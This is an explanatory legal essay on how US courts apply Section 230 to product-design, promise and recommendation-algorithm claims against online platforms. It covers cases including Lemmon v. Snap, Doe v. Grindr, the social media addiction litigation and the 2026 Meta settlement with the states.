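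The parents of two of the men sued Snap for negligent design. They alleged that news articles, an online petition, at least three accidents and an earlier lawsuit should have made Snap aware of what its users believed. Snap had warned users not to use the filter while driving, but the parents said the warnings did not work.

The trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230. In *Lemmon v. Snap*, Wardlaw (2021) reversed the dismissal, finding that Snap failed two parts of the three-part test. The parents relied on a manufacturer's duty not to design a product with an unreasonable risk of injury. Publishers generally do not owe this duty, and Snap could have met it without altering anything its users created. Snap had also built the filter and the reward system itself, so the claim did not depend on information from anyone else.

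The parents stated in their complaint that "no one is harmed by the post" and that the danger was the speeding. Brown sent a picture shortly before the crash, but Wardlaw treated it only as evidence that the filter had the effect the parents described. The parents would have had the same claim if the app had saved the picture to his phone and sent it to nobody, but they could not blame Snap for showing the young men pictures of friends speeding. At trial, it would be hard to separate the filter from the sharing of pictures, since part of the appeal of a 100-mile-per-hour picture is showing it to someone.

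Goldman (2021), in *The Ninth Circuit’s Confusing Ruling Over Snapchat’s Speed Filter*, thought the decision more likely meant that Section 230 still applies when a design defect produces third-party content, which would cover most lawsuits. The digital-rights group EFF also reads the decision narrowly, to mean that a company may be liable for a defective tool but not for what other people make with it.

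A trial judge in Oregon soon read it more generously. Omegle paired strangers at random for video chats. In 2014 it matched an eleven-year-old girl, A.M., with a man in his late thirties. He blackmailed her into sending him sexual images for three years and, according to Midpage's *A.M. v. Omegle.com* (2022), made her recruit other children. She sued Omegle over its design and lack of warnings.

Mosman let those claims proceed in *A.M. v. Omegle.com, LLC* in July 2022. Legal Reader quotes his reasoning that Omegle could have met its duty by "designing a product so that it did not match minors and adults". Internet Cases' *Section 230 immunity did not protect Omegle in product liability lawsuit* reports that, under his reasoning, Omegle would have had to change its design and warnings, but not its users' content.

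Days earlier, a judge in Texas had dismissed the student's suit against Snap over the teacher who groomed him, and Bloomberg Government's *Tech’s Online Content Shield Dented by Product Liability Claims* (2022) noted the contrast. Goldman, in *Omegle Denied Section 230 Dismissal*, calls the two theories identical, but one difference seems important. The teacher already knew the student, while Omegle chose the man A.M. would meet before either had said a word. Even so, most of the harm to A.M. came through what the man said to her afterward, which makes her case less clear-cut than *Lemmon*.

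### Promises

Cecilia Barnes lost her negligence claim against Yahoo but kept her claim for promissory estoppel, which can make a promise binding without a full contract if someone relied on it. O'Scannlain reasoned that promising to remove a fake profile is a separate act from removing it. A company can make that promise without acting on it, and its duty then comes from the promise.

The distinction matters even though Yahoo would have had to do the same thing under either claim. A promise binds only the company that chose to make it, whereas a negligence rule would apply to every service, including those that had promised nothing. Congress was trying to prevent that kind of general duty.

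The Ninth Circuit applied this reasoning to an app's whole user base in 2024. Yolo was an add-on to Snapchat that let teenagers post questions and receive anonymous answers. It told new users that they would be "banned for any inappropriate usage" and that it would reveal the identity of anyone who sent harassing messages. It had ten million active users and no more than ten employees. Carson Bride, a teenager who received a stream of humiliating and sexual messages through the app, searched for a way to identify the senders and found none. He died by suicide in June 2020. His mother later wrote to Yolo's address for law enforcement, but the message bounced. She and three young users sued.

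In *The Estate of Carson Bride v. Yolo Technologies, Inc*, Siler (2024) let the misrepresentation claims go forward because they sought to hold Yolo to its own statements. He rejected the product-liability claims, in which the plaintiffs argued that anonymity alone made the app unreasonably dangerous to minors, because the danger came from other users' messages. He also rejected the warning claim because Yolo knew only of a general risk of harm that exists across the internet, whereas Internet Brands allegedly knew of a threat from two particular men.

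Siler also wrote that anonymity is common online and easy to achieve, so the court could not call it unreasonably dangerous. Here Siler was addressing whether the design was defective under tort law, not whether Section 230 protects it. The court also did not decide whether several features together made the app dangerous, because the plaintiffs raised that argument only in their last brief and the court refused to consider it.

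The trial judge dismissed the surviving claims in May 2026. Yolo had stopped paying its lawyers and did not defend itself, but the judge had still refused in March to enter judgment against it. Goldman (2026) recounts in *The YOLO Remand Shows Why the 9th Circuit Should Stop Carving Up* that the judge found terms such as "inappropriate usage" too vague to enforce and read Yolo's statements as threats to bullies, not promises to their victims. Goldman blames the appeals court for giving the families false hope. The outcome shows that ordinary tort law can defeat a weak claim without Section 230, but the dismissal came 21 months after the appeal, and a company with lawyers would have had to pay them throughout.

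### Selling goods

Amazon has faced real suits like the one the buyer brought against the bicycle marketplace over a loose brake cable. Outside sellers supply a large share of what people buy on Amazon, and some are hard to find or sue after an injury. Heather Oberdorf bought a dog collar from one of these sellers. Its ring broke, and the leash sprang back and blinded her in one eye.

In *Oberdorf v. Amazon.com* (2019), a Third Circuit panel held that Section 230 barred Heather Oberdorf's claim to the extent that she wanted Amazon to add a warning to the listing for a dog collar, but not her claims about Amazon's part in selling it. The full court later set that ruling aside, and the parties settled before the Pennsylvania Supreme Court could decide whether Amazon counted as the seller. The panel's treatment of warnings is hard to reconcile with *Internet Brands*, since Amazon would have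 written the warning itself.

Courts are more divided over state law. In *Erie Insurance v. Amazon* (2019), a case about a headlamp that set fire to a house, the Fourth Circuit agreed that Section 230 was no defense to a claim against a seller. Amazon still won, because it had never owned the headlamp and so was not its seller under Maryland law. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a case about a laptop battery that exploded, a California appeal court held Amazon liable for defects because it had stored and shipped the battery and taken the payment. The Texas Supreme Court sided with Amazon in 2021. An injured buyer's chances of winning therefore depend mostly on the state where they live.

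Cases are harder for courts when the company handles only the booking. Goldman's *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* describes two rulings on Airbnb, the home-rental site, issued eleven days apart in 2025. One upheld a New Orleans rule against collecting fees for unlicensed rentals, because Airbnb could leave the listings up if it took no money for them. The other accepted Airbnb's objection to a Nevada county rule requiring it to monitor and deactivate listings.

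### Why causation by content is not the test

In all of these cases the platform can argue that the injury would not have happened but for something a user posted. The Fifth Circuit in *MySpace* and the trial judge in *Yolo* reasoned that way. The Ninth Circuit rejects this argument. Clifton conceded that Model Mayhem's hosting of Doe's profile was a but-for cause of her injuries, since the men would not have found her without it. But publishing is a but-for cause of nearly everything an internet publisher does, so a but-for test would turn (c)(1) into a general immunity. It would also have defeated Barnes's promise claim, because without the fake profiles Yahoo would have had no reason to make its promise.

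The court asks instead where the duty comes from and what it requires, the two questions in *Calise*. Siler tightened the second question, so that a claim fails under it only if moderation is "the only option" for meeting the duty, and not just because a company might respond by removing posts.

A related idea survives in *Lemmon*, where Wardlaw wrote that plaintiffs plead around the statute when their claims depend on third-party content "without which no liability could have existed". Her wording concerns whether liability depends on the content, whereas the but-for test concerns whether the injury does. Barnes would not have suffered without the profiles, but Yahoo would have broken its promise even if the profiles had been lawful. Siler rejected the but-for test, then came close to applying it to Yolo's design when he asked what the harm was if not "the harassing and bullying posts of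 others".

### Two limits: Grindr and failed reporting tools

A boy in Canada joined Grindr at fifteen by saying he was over eighteen. On four consecutive days in April 2019, the app matched him with four men, and he alleges that each of them raped him. Three of the men later received criminal sentences. He sued Grindr for defective design, failure to warn, negligence and misrepresentation, and in February 2025 the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred all of these claims.

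The court's opinion, reproduced in FindLaw's *Doe v. Grindr Inc*, rests on its view that Grindr could meet a duty to keep adults and children apart only by monitoring third-party content and stopping adults from communicating with minors. Unlike Snap's speed filter, Grindr's matching feature was not independent of the company's role as a publisher. The boy did not allege that Grindr knew about any particular attackers, so *Internet Brands* did not help him. A statement that the app was "designed to create a safe and secure environment" was too general to count as a promise.

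Little of *Omegle* remains good law after this ruling, since Ninth Circuit rulings bind judges in Oregon. But the court did not explain why monitoring was Grindr's only option. Grindr could have checked ages when people joined, as Julie Doe's family had wanted MySpace to do. The best reply is that deciding who may use a service is a publisher's decision, like a newspaper's choice of contributors. Another California judge adopted that view in 2025 in a case about Facebook's owner. That view is coherent, but it gives platforms more protection than Siler's wording does.

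Six months later the same court allowed a different design claim to proceed. A trafficker had blackmailed two thirteen-year-old boys into making sexual images, and a video of them appeared on Twitter. One boy and his mother reported it. Twitter replied that it had found no violation. It removed the posts nine days after the first report, once the Department of Homeland Security had intervened. By then the posts had more than 150,000 views.

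Forrest (2025), in *Doe 1 v. Twitter, Inc*, sorted the alleged defects by what it would take to fix them. The claim about Twitter's reporting form survived because Twitter could make the form easier to find and use without looking at any post. The claims that Twitter should have blocked reported posts during a review and stopped its search function from responding to traffickers' hashtags failed because those changes would require it to decide what to publish. A separate negligence claim survived because federal law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material to a national clearinghouse once they have actual knowledge of it, and the plaintiffs did not ask Twitter to search for anything.

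In *Bogard v. TikTok Inc*, a case in the Northern District of California, plaintiffs tried to extend that ruling. They had reported videos of choking games, drug sales and other dangerous material to TikTok and YouTube, and claimed that the companies' automated tools were defective because they found violations in fewer than 5 percent of the videos. Judge Virginia DeMarchi dismissed the case in December 2025. The Twitter plaintiffs had complained that the form was hard to use, while these plaintiffs could use the tools but objected to the results. Fixing the alleged defect would have required the companies to make different decisions about which videos to remove.

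DeMarchi treated three of the companies' statements differently, including TikTok's claim that "every report that is sent to TikTok is checked". Section 230 did not protect these statements, because a company can stop making a false statement without changing how it moderates. The claims based on them still failed because no plaintiff alleged having relied on the statements. Goldman's *District Court Again Rejects Plaintiffs’ Attempts to Manufacture Common Law Notice-and-Takedown Duties* calls such statements "liability traps" and urges services to remove anything that resembles a promise about moderation. If services follow this advice, the rule on promises will reduce the number of promises they make without making users safer.

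### Are these just content claims under another name?

Critics of these rulings, especially Goldman, object that almost any complaint about a post can be rewritten as a complaint about design. A plaintiff who is barred from arguing that a platform should have removed a post can argue instead that it should have built a system that would have removed it. *Bogard* supports this objection, because the plaintiffs began to describe the same tools as an automated product after losing the first round, and their lawyer conceded that the new complaint did not contain a completely new set of facts.

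Other judges have accepted design claims more readily. In a 2025 Rhode Island case that Goldman describes, someone sent the police false reports about a man through an anonymous tip service, and officers confronted him aggressively. The judge let the man sue the service for defective design, though it is hard to see what was wrong with the product apart from the lies sent through it. Two months later, a California judge was stricter and rejected a claim that Apple should have built in software to detect known images of child abuse.

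Plaintiffs reply that a manufacturer's duty exists regardless of what users post. *Lemmon* supports this, because a filter that appears to reward driving at 100 miles per hour would be dangerous even if the driver were the only person on Snapchat. Yolo's anonymous messaging app, however, would be harmless if nobody sent messages on it.

Yet the reply addresses only the source of the duty. Snap, TikTok and Grindr may all owe a duty to design safe products, but if the only way to meet it is to review what users post, the company must do a publisher's work. The objection therefore supports insisting on the second question in *Calise*, but it doesn't justify rejecting all design claims. Cases about matching fall in between. The boy on Grindr was hurt because the app introduced him to four men, and the words of their messages had little to do with it. A court could require a safer way of making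 introductions without requiring anyone to read the messages, so *Grindr* applies the test less convincingly than *Yolo* does.

### Whether an app is a product

Plaintiffs and platforms also often dispute whether an app is a product. This matters because many states hold the makers of defective products strictly liable, meaning the plaintiff doesn't have to prove carelessness. Courts developed that rule for physical goods and have been reluctant to extend it to ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit refused to apply it to a mushroom guide whose readers had become seriously ill after relying on it. *From Alpha to Omegle*, an article in a University of Miami law journal, describes how TikTok defended a suit over a girl's death by citing a Third Circuit ruling that an algorithm is not a product.

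Whether tort law treats something as a product is a separate question from whether Section 230 bars the claim. A dog collar is plainly a product, but Amazon could still argue that it had not sold the collar. In *Lemmon*, Wardlaw called Snapchat a product when describing the parents' claim, but did not examine whether tort law treats software as one. If it does not, the parents could still argue ordinary negligence, which does not require a product. Proving that Yolo's app was a product would not have helped the plaintiffs in that case, because Section 230 barred their claims regardless.

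DeMarchi's order in *Bogard* treats product liability and Section 230 as separate questions. She first held that the plaintiffs had no product-liability claim under California law even if the reporting tools were products, because they were really objecting to the companies' judgments about content. She then considered Section 230 and reached the same result for a different reason. She accepted that a reporting tool could be a defective product in some circumstances, as the federal judge in the social media addiction cases had held in 2023. Chatbot makers now also face the question of whether their software is a product, in suits over text generated by their own models.

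## The social media addiction cases and the timing of the defense

The largest test of design claims is a set of lawsuits that accuse social media companies of addicting children. By November 2023, hundreds of families, over 140 school districts and more than thirty state attorneys general had sued the owners of Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat in federal court. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland, California, manages the federal cases as a multidistrict litigation, in which one judge handles the early stages of many similar suits. Judge Carolyn Kuhl in Los Angeles manages a parallel group in California's state courts.

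The companies earn most of their money from advertising, so their income depends on how long people use their apps. The plaintiffs allege that the companies built the apps to keep children watching after they wanted to stop, and that the children suffered anxiety, depression and self-harm. Particular messages hurt Yolo's users, but under this theory no single post has to be harmful. If cooking videos keep a child awake until four every morning, the harm comes from the time spent watching rather than the content of the videos.

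### Sorting the features

The companies wanted Gonzalez Rogers to dismiss the whole complaint under Section 230 and the First Amendment, and the plaintiffs wanted all of it to proceed. In her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2023), she rejected this "all or nothing" approach and considered each alleged defect separately. She asked, in effect, whether the company could fix the defect without changing what it published or how. She sorted the design claims as follows.

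| Aspect of the app | Section 230 barred claims over | Section 230 did not bar claims over |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | Endless feeds; no default limits on use; no blocks at night or in school hours | No tools for users to limit their own time |
| Notifications | Timing of alerts about other users' content | Timing of alerts about the company's own content |
| Child safety | Recommending children's accounts to adult strangers; sharing children's locations; private chats | Weak age checks; weak parental controls; poor tools for reporting predators |
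| Content | Algorithms that promote addictive use; short or disappearing posts | Filters that alter a person's appearance; no labels on filtered images |
| Leaving | None | Obstacles to deleting an account |

Some of these distinctions are narrow. Gonzalez Rogers allowed a claim over the lack of an optional timer, because a company that offers one can still show as many videos as the user wants. She treated a default limit as a restriction on publishing, because it would stop the company from showing videos after a certain time. Section 230 did not cover alerts about a company's own material, such as Snapchat's trophies, because no third party had written them, but she held that the First Amendment barred the claim over their timing.

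Going feature by feature is better than asking whether a whole case is "about" content, but parts of the middle column are now hard to defend. Gonzalez Rogers ruled before *Calise*, in which the Ninth Circuit asked whether a duty would force a company to monitor third-party content. A company can make its app shut at midnight without checking what any video is about. But the Ninth Circuit's *Grindr* ruling supports her treatment of features that introduce children to adults.

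Her list also covers only design. She let the families proceed with a separate claim of negligence per se, which treats breaking a safety statute as carelessness. In later rulings on the suits by states and school districts, she expressed "skepticism" about claims that the companies should have warned users of addictive features, but allowed those claims "for now".

In October 2023, Kuhl held that, despite Section 230, plaintiffs could sue over harm from "infinite scroll", which loads new posts for as long as the user keeps scrolling. The federal order reached the opposite conclusion a month later, so the same companies faced that claim in Los Angeles but not in Oakland.

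### The Los Angeles trial

The first addiction case to reach a jury was in Kuhl's court. The plaintiff, whom court papers call K.G.M., was twenty at the time of the verdict. She said the design of Instagram and YouTube had caused her to use them compulsively from the age of six, according to *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. She sued in July 2023 for negligence and negligent failure to warn.

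Before the trial, Meta asked Kuhl to rule in its favor, arguing that infinite scroll had merely led K.G.M. to watch content. Kuhl answered in the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Ruling on Submitted Matter* (2025) that a feature can be a cause of harm even when it works by driving someone to keep watching harmful content. K.G.M. had testified that infinite scroll harmed her and that YouTube's autoplay, which starts the next video automatically, contributed to her addiction. An expert was prepared to testify that such features can cause the kind of harm she described. On the warning claim, K.G.M.'s mother said she had learned of the dangers from a television program and would never have given her daughter a phone if she had known earlier. Kuhl left causation for the jury to decide.

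On March 25, 2026, the jury found that Meta and Google had negligently designed and operated their platforms and had failed to warn of the risks. It awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70 percent.

The jury instructions, quoted in Calvert's *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict is Troubling* (2026), were meant to keep third-party content out of the verdict. Jurors could not hold a company liable for allowing third-party content to appear or for "recommending any third-party content" to K.G.M. They could hold it liable only if the design or operation of its platform was a "substantial factor" in her harm.

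Calvert, a media-law scholar who opposes the verdict, says the jury found that content was not what harmed the plaintiff. The verdict did not require that finding. An injury can have several substantial factors, so the jurors could have blamed the design and still believed that some of the videos also harmed her.

Critics doubt that anyone can separate a platform's features from its content. Calvert quotes the columnist David French, who objects that a social media site delivers speech and not a drug, and the constitutional scholar Erwin Chemerinsky, who points out that novels and television series also use cliffhangers to hold their audience. They are right that an endless feed of blank squares would addict nobody. But that proves only that content was a but-for cause, and both Kuhl and the Ninth Circuit reject but-for causation as the test for Section 230. The evidence about this plaintiff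 is a more serious difficulty. The *Wall Street Journal*'s editorial board noted that she had been exposed to domestic abuse as a young child, which can also make mental illness more likely. The verdict also concerns only one person, so it is weak evidence of how often these features injure children.

After the trial, Meta returned to Section 230, arguing on June 4 that K.G.M. was addicted to third-party content and not to the platforms (Varona, 2026, *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). Five days later, Kuhl refused to set the verdict aside. She found substantial evidence that Instagram's design caused the harm "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared" (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*). She also noted that she had repeatedly told the jury not to consider content (Insurance Journal, 2026). Meta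 and Google said they would appeal.

### New Mexico and Massachusetts

A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury found against Meta in a suit by the state. That case relied on the state's Unfair Practices Act, and the jury set the penalty at $375 million, according to the law firm Hollingsworth LLP. Platformer's *Can you have child safety and Section 230, too?* reports that jurors believed Meta had misled users about the safety of its platform. Such a claim resembles the misrepresentation claims against Yolo because it concerns what the company itself said.

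The state then asked a judge to find that Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with public health or safety. It also asked the judge to require effective age checks and ban encrypted messages from minors. *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that on August 7 the judge ordered a $567 million fund for young people's mental health, bringing Meta's total in New Mexico to almost $950 million. A ban on encryption would raise a harder Section 230 question than the deception verdict, because it would control how users may message one another.

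Massachusetts produced the most important appellate ruling on the design theory. Its attorney general had sued Meta over four features of Instagram: frequent notifications, infinite scroll with autoplay, disappearing posts, and "intermittent variable rewards", meaning likes and new posts that arrive unpredictably, like slot machine payouts. The state also alleged that Meta had lied about Instagram's safety and about keeping out children under thirteen.

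Meta argued that deciding how, when and for how long to show people's posts is what a publisher does. Justice Wendlandt of the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court rejected that argument in *Commonwealth vs. Meta Platforms, Inc*, issued on April 10, 2026. She read "publisher" in its common-law sense, so that subsection (c)(1) protects a service from claims over "harms stemming from user-generated content". The state alleged harm from Meta's own design and statements, so its claims could proceed. Meta could still contest the allegations later.

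Gonzalez Rogers had barred design claims over most of these features. The two judges reached different results because she asked whether fixing a feature would change how a company publishes, while Wendlandt asked whether the injury came from what users had posted. Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims* (2026) notes that the Massachusetts court acknowledged case law supporting Meta's broader reading.

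Goldman writes in *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230* that the decision severely limits, and perhaps eliminates, the statute in Massachusetts. The statute still protects platforms in some cases. Kenneth Zeran would lose under Wendlandt's test because the content of the posts about T-shirts injured him, and the dentist in the forum example would lose too. But platforms in Massachusetts have lost most of their protection for how they present posts, at least when a plaintiff can plausibly say that the content did not matter, and plaintiffs' lawyers will make that argument whenever they can.

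### The settlement with the states

In June 2026 Meta asked the US Supreme Court for more time to seek review of the Massachusetts ruling. The federal trial of the other states' claims began in Oakland on August 18. On August 26, before the Court could take up the Massachusetts case, the parties announced a settlement covering that case and the other states' claims. Meta would pay at least $12.2 billion, and up to $17.1 billion if TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube accept similar terms, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026). The payments would run over ten years.

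The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the changes Meta would make for users under eighteen. These users would have a default limit of two hours a day and no access between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent could lift either restriction. Meta would also hide like counts, remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, check ages more reliably and submit to an independent auditor.

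Gonzalez Rogers held in 2023 that families could not base a design claim on the absence of default time limits or night-time blocks (the middle column of the table), and she later found that Section 230 also barred parts of the states' claims. Because a company can agree to change its product whether or not a court could have held it liable for the old version, the states may have obtained through negotiation some changes they could not have won at trial.

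*AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta That Requires Design Changes* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2026) says the April ruling helped make the deal possible. That is plausible, but Meta was also eight days into a trial in which it faced a demand for $1.4 trillion, according to Stanciuc. The settlement still needed a court's approval when the states announced it. It sets no precedent and does not resolve the suits by families and school districts, whose first federal trials are due to start in February 2027.

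### Why timing matters

K.G.M.'s case took almost three years from her complaint to Kuhl's refusal to overturn the verdict. The companies raised Section 230 in challenging the pleadings in 2023. Meta and Google raised it again before trial in 2025, and Meta did so once more after the verdict. If an appeals court agrees with Meta, the company will win a case that a judge could have dismissed in the first few months.

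The defense is most valuable at that early point. Once a judge denies a motion to dismiss, the parties move on to discovery, in which they exchange documents and question witnesses under oath. Discovery can cost far more than the motion. Suppose the dentist in the forum example claims that the town forum has a defective complaint button, and the judge wrongly lets the suit proceed. The company that runs the forum would have to search its email, send its staff to depositions and perhaps pay for a trial, all before an appeals court could correct the mistake. Deleting the post and paying the dentist to settle would cost less.

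An immediate appeal would reduce that pressure. Federal law normally gives each side one appeal, after the trial court issues a final judgment. The privacy group EPIC explains that without this rule, parties could drag out cases and make them more expensive by appealing each decision separately. Courts allow an exception for a few rulings called collateral orders. To qualify, a ruling must conclusively settle an important question that is separate from the merits, and it must affect a right that an appeal after judgment would come too late to protect.

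That last condition depends on the distinction between immunity from suit and a defense to liability. Immunity from suit, which government officials have in many civil rights cases, is a right not to go through the case at all, so a defendant who has been through a trial has already lost it. A defense to liability is only a right not to be held liable, and an appeals court can enforce it after trial by reversing the judgment.

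### The Ninth Circuit's ruling of August 2026

Before any trial, Meta appealed Gonzalez Rogers's rulings on the states' and school districts' claims, and TikTok joined it. On August 10, 2026, in the Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, Judge Jacqueline Nguyen held for a three-judge panel that Section 230 is a defense to liability. The court therefore had no power to hear the appeals yet, and it did not decide whether Section 230 covers the features in dispute.

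Meta relied mainly on subsection (e)(3), which rules out liability under inconsistent state law and separately forbids any cause of action to be "brought" under it. Meta argued that if the statute protected services only from liability, the words about bringing a cause of action would add nothing. Nguyen suggested that those words might cover suits for a court order or a declaration, since "liability" could mean damages alone. The words about liability might cover orders by state agencies, which need not involve a cause of action. She also thought that Congress might have repeated itself to be safe.

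Nguyen found support in the drafting history. The House version of (e)(3) contained only the sentence that lets states enforce laws consistent with Section 230. The negotiators added the sentence Meta relied on, and their report described the changes to the House text as "minor modifications". She thought it would be surprising if a minor modification had created a right to avoid trial.

Meta's reading of "brought" is natural, and Nguyen could only guess at why Congress used both phrases. But (e)(3) covers only state and local law. If it were the source of an immunity from suit, a platform could appeal immediately when a judge let a state negligence claim proceed, but not when the claim arose under a federal statute. Congress has also been much clearer elsewhere, as in an antitrust provision Nguyen cited that expressly protects certain defendants from the "cost, burden, and risk of discovery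 and trial". The Supreme Court has said that a right to avoid trial normally needs an explicit guarantee, and Section 230 has no comparable language.

Some earlier Ninth Circuit opinions, including *Lemmon*, had called Section 230 an immunity "from suit". Nguyen treated this as loose wording, because none of those cases had decided whether a denial could be appealed immediately. The Tenth Circuit, the only other federal appeals court to have decided the question directly, had reached the same answer in 2016.

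Nguyen added that Meta did not meet the other conditions either. Gonzalez Rogers had said she might revisit the warning claims, so her ruling was not conclusive. A court also cannot apply Section 230 without examining what duty the plaintiff alleges, so the Section 230 question is not separate from the merits.

The Massachusetts court had allowed Meta to appeal immediately under state procedural rules. Meta therefore got an early ruling in Massachusetts, where the court read the defense narrowly, but had to wait for one in the federal courts in California.

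### The duck-bites objection

Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026), by Mike Masnick, argues that Section 230 protects speech through early dismissal, because the threat of a long case is enough to make many sites remove whatever someone complains about. He relies on a passage from *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*, a 2008 Ninth Circuit decision about a roommate-finding site. Judge Alex Kozinski wrote that courts must resolve close cases in favor of immunity, or websites would face "death by ten thousand duck-bites" fighting off weak claims. Nguyen cited *Roommates* several times but did not discuss this passage.

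Kozinski's passage is about how judges should decide close cases, not when a losing defendant may appeal. A trial judge can still follow his advice and dismiss a doubtful claim at the start. If the service wins its motion, the plaintiff has to appeal, as before. A service that loses can still ask the trial judge for permission to appeal early, although Gonzalez Rogers refused Meta that permission on the families' claims. The ruling took away less than Masnick's title suggests, because the Ninth Circuit had never held that services had a right to an immediate appeal.

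Cope (2026), writing for EFF in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, still makes a good point that Meta can afford these lawsuits but smaller services cannot, which gives the smaller services a reason to take down users' speech. The risk is greatest where the law is least settled, as it now is for design claims, because judges are more likely to deny a motion that an appeals court would have granted. The Ninth Circuit could have reduced the uncertainty by deciding which features Section 230 covers, but under its own ruling it has to wait for a final judgment. As of early December 2026, that ruling appears to have stood without rehearing or Supreme Court review.

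### How often the defense succeeds

The best-known counts of Section 230 rulings are old. In *Free Speech Savior or Shield for Scoundrels* (2010), law professor David Ardia studied 184 decisions and found that more than a third of the claims survived the defense. Courts took nearly a year on average to rule on it, so even services that won had often paid lawyers for months.

In 2020, the Internet Association, a trade group that represented Google, Facebook and other platforms, published a review of more than 500 decisions. Courts based their rulings mainly on Section 230 in about 42 percent of them. In more than a quarter, courts dismissed the claims for other reasons, such as the plaintiff's failure to allege every element of a tort. The association had an interest in showing that the statute did not protect platforms from every claim.

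Neither percentage gives the odds for a lawsuit filed today. The two are not comparable, because Ardia counted claims that survived and the association counted the grounds on which courts decided. Both studies relied on court decisions, so they left out suits that settled early and suits that lawyers never filed because they expected to lose. Defamation was the most common kind of claim in the association's sample, and both studies predate *Lemmon* and the addiction cases. Gonzalez Rogers's 2023 order would be hard to classify in either study because she let the same design claim proceed over some features and barred it over others.

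## Recommendation algorithms

Facebook, TikTok and YouTube hold far more posts than anyone could look through, so their software picks a few for each user. It usually predicts which posts that user will watch, like or reply to, and shows those first. The addiction plaintiffs complained that the software kept children watching for too long. Other plaintiffs object to what it picked, such as terrorist propaganda or a video of a deadly stunt.

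Suppose the town forum adds software of this kind. The program detects that one reader follows health topics, puts the false post about the dentist's needles at the top of her page, and sends her an alert. The dentist sues over the placement and the alert. Under the three-part test, the dentist can argue that Section 230 does not apply because pushing a post to a chosen reader is not something a publisher does, or because choosing the post for her is the company's own speech, so the information did not come from someone else. Most federal appeals courts that have ruled on these arguments have rejected them. The Third Circuit accepted the second argument in 2024, and judges elsewhere have written that they would do the same if precedent allowed it.

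### Selection as publishing

The leading case, *Force v. Facebook, Inc.* (2019), arose from attacks in Israel between 2014 and 2016. The relatives of Taylor Force, a graduate student stabbed to death in Tel Aviv, and other victims' families sued Facebook. They claimed that its algorithms had suggested Hamas's content, and people and groups connected with Hamas, to users likely to be interested. The Second Circuit voted two to one to uphold the dismissal of the suit.

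Proskauer's *Facebook Shielded by CDA Immunity Against Federal Claims* quotes Judge Christopher Droney's reasoning that bringing users and content together had been "a fundamental result of publishing third-party content on the Internet since its beginning". An editor who puts an article on a homepage also shows it to people who would otherwise have missed it. An algorithm may match more content with readers, but Droney did not think that doing this more effectively would make a platform any less a publisher.

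The Ninth Circuit reached the same result weeks later in *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software Group*. The Experience Project, a social site, used machine learning to recommend discussion groups to its members and emailed them when someone replied. One member died after buying drugs from another he had met there. The court held that recommendations and notifications are tools for communicating other people's content and "not content in and of themselves". In 2025, in *M.P. v. Meta*, the Fourth Circuit rejected a suit that blamed Facebook's algorithm for radicalizing the gunman in the 2015 Charleston church shooting. The plaintiff was the daughter of a pastor killed in the attack. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) cites the case as an example of how broadly courts still apply the statute to recommendations.

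In the largest claim, two women from Myanmar's mostly Muslim Rohingya minority sued Meta for at least $150 billion on behalf of people driven from their villages, alleging negligence and defective design. They alleged that Meta had arranged for phones sold in Myanmar to come with Facebook installed, and that an algorithm dating from 2009 favored posts that drew the most reactions. Judge Ryan Nelson illustrated their theory with a user who posts a recipe for fish curry and then a false story about a Rohingya conspiracy. The story attracts furious comments, so the software shows it to more people, and the user learns that posts like it get attention.

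In April 2026, Judge Nelson held for the Ninth Circuit that "matching users with content is publishing conduct", even when the user has not asked for the content. He contrasted the case with *Lemmon*, where the speed filter was dangerous regardless of what anyone posted. The contrast seems right, because the plaintiffs would have had nothing to sue over if the same algorithm had filled Myanmar's feeds with harmless posts.

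All three judges on the panel nevertheless thought their court's precedents had stretched the word "publisher" too far. They joined separate opinions calling for a larger panel of the court to reconsider those precedents.

### Selection as matchmaking

Much of their criticism goes back to Katzmann's (2019) dissent in *Force v. Facebook, Inc.*, which asked readers to imagine an author who gets a call from an acquaintance. The acquaintance has read everything published by this author and by another, and thinks the two would get along. He passes on the other author's contact details and a link to her work, then calls again with more names. Most people would call him a matchmaker rather than the publisher of the other author's books.

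Katzmann concluded that when Facebook makes a suggestion, it sends its own message that it thinks this particular reader will like this particular thing, according to Courthouse News' *Facebook Not Liable for Connecting Terrorists Among Users*. He also concluded that suggesting friends, groups and events went beyond publishing because Facebook was "proactively creating networks of people", as Bloomberg quoted him.

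The argument about networks is the stronger of the two, because a suggestion that two strangers become friends, like a match on Grindr, need not display anything either of them has written. The argument about messages is weaker because publishers constantly recommend things. Goldman, in *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*, points out that every decision to publish puts some material ahead of the rest, and that book publishers promote their books.

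Judge Marsha Berzon, who sat on the Rohingya panel, would apply Section 230 to decisions to publish, withdraw or alter a post, but not to decisions to recommend one. She compares a recommending website to a "direct marketer, matchmaker, or recruiter". Goldman replies that her distinction would reduce Section 230 to a protection for file storage, which goes too far, since a forum that listed its posts by date would still be protected. But a service with a billion posts has to show some of them first, and Berzon's test offers little guidance on how to do that without losing protection.

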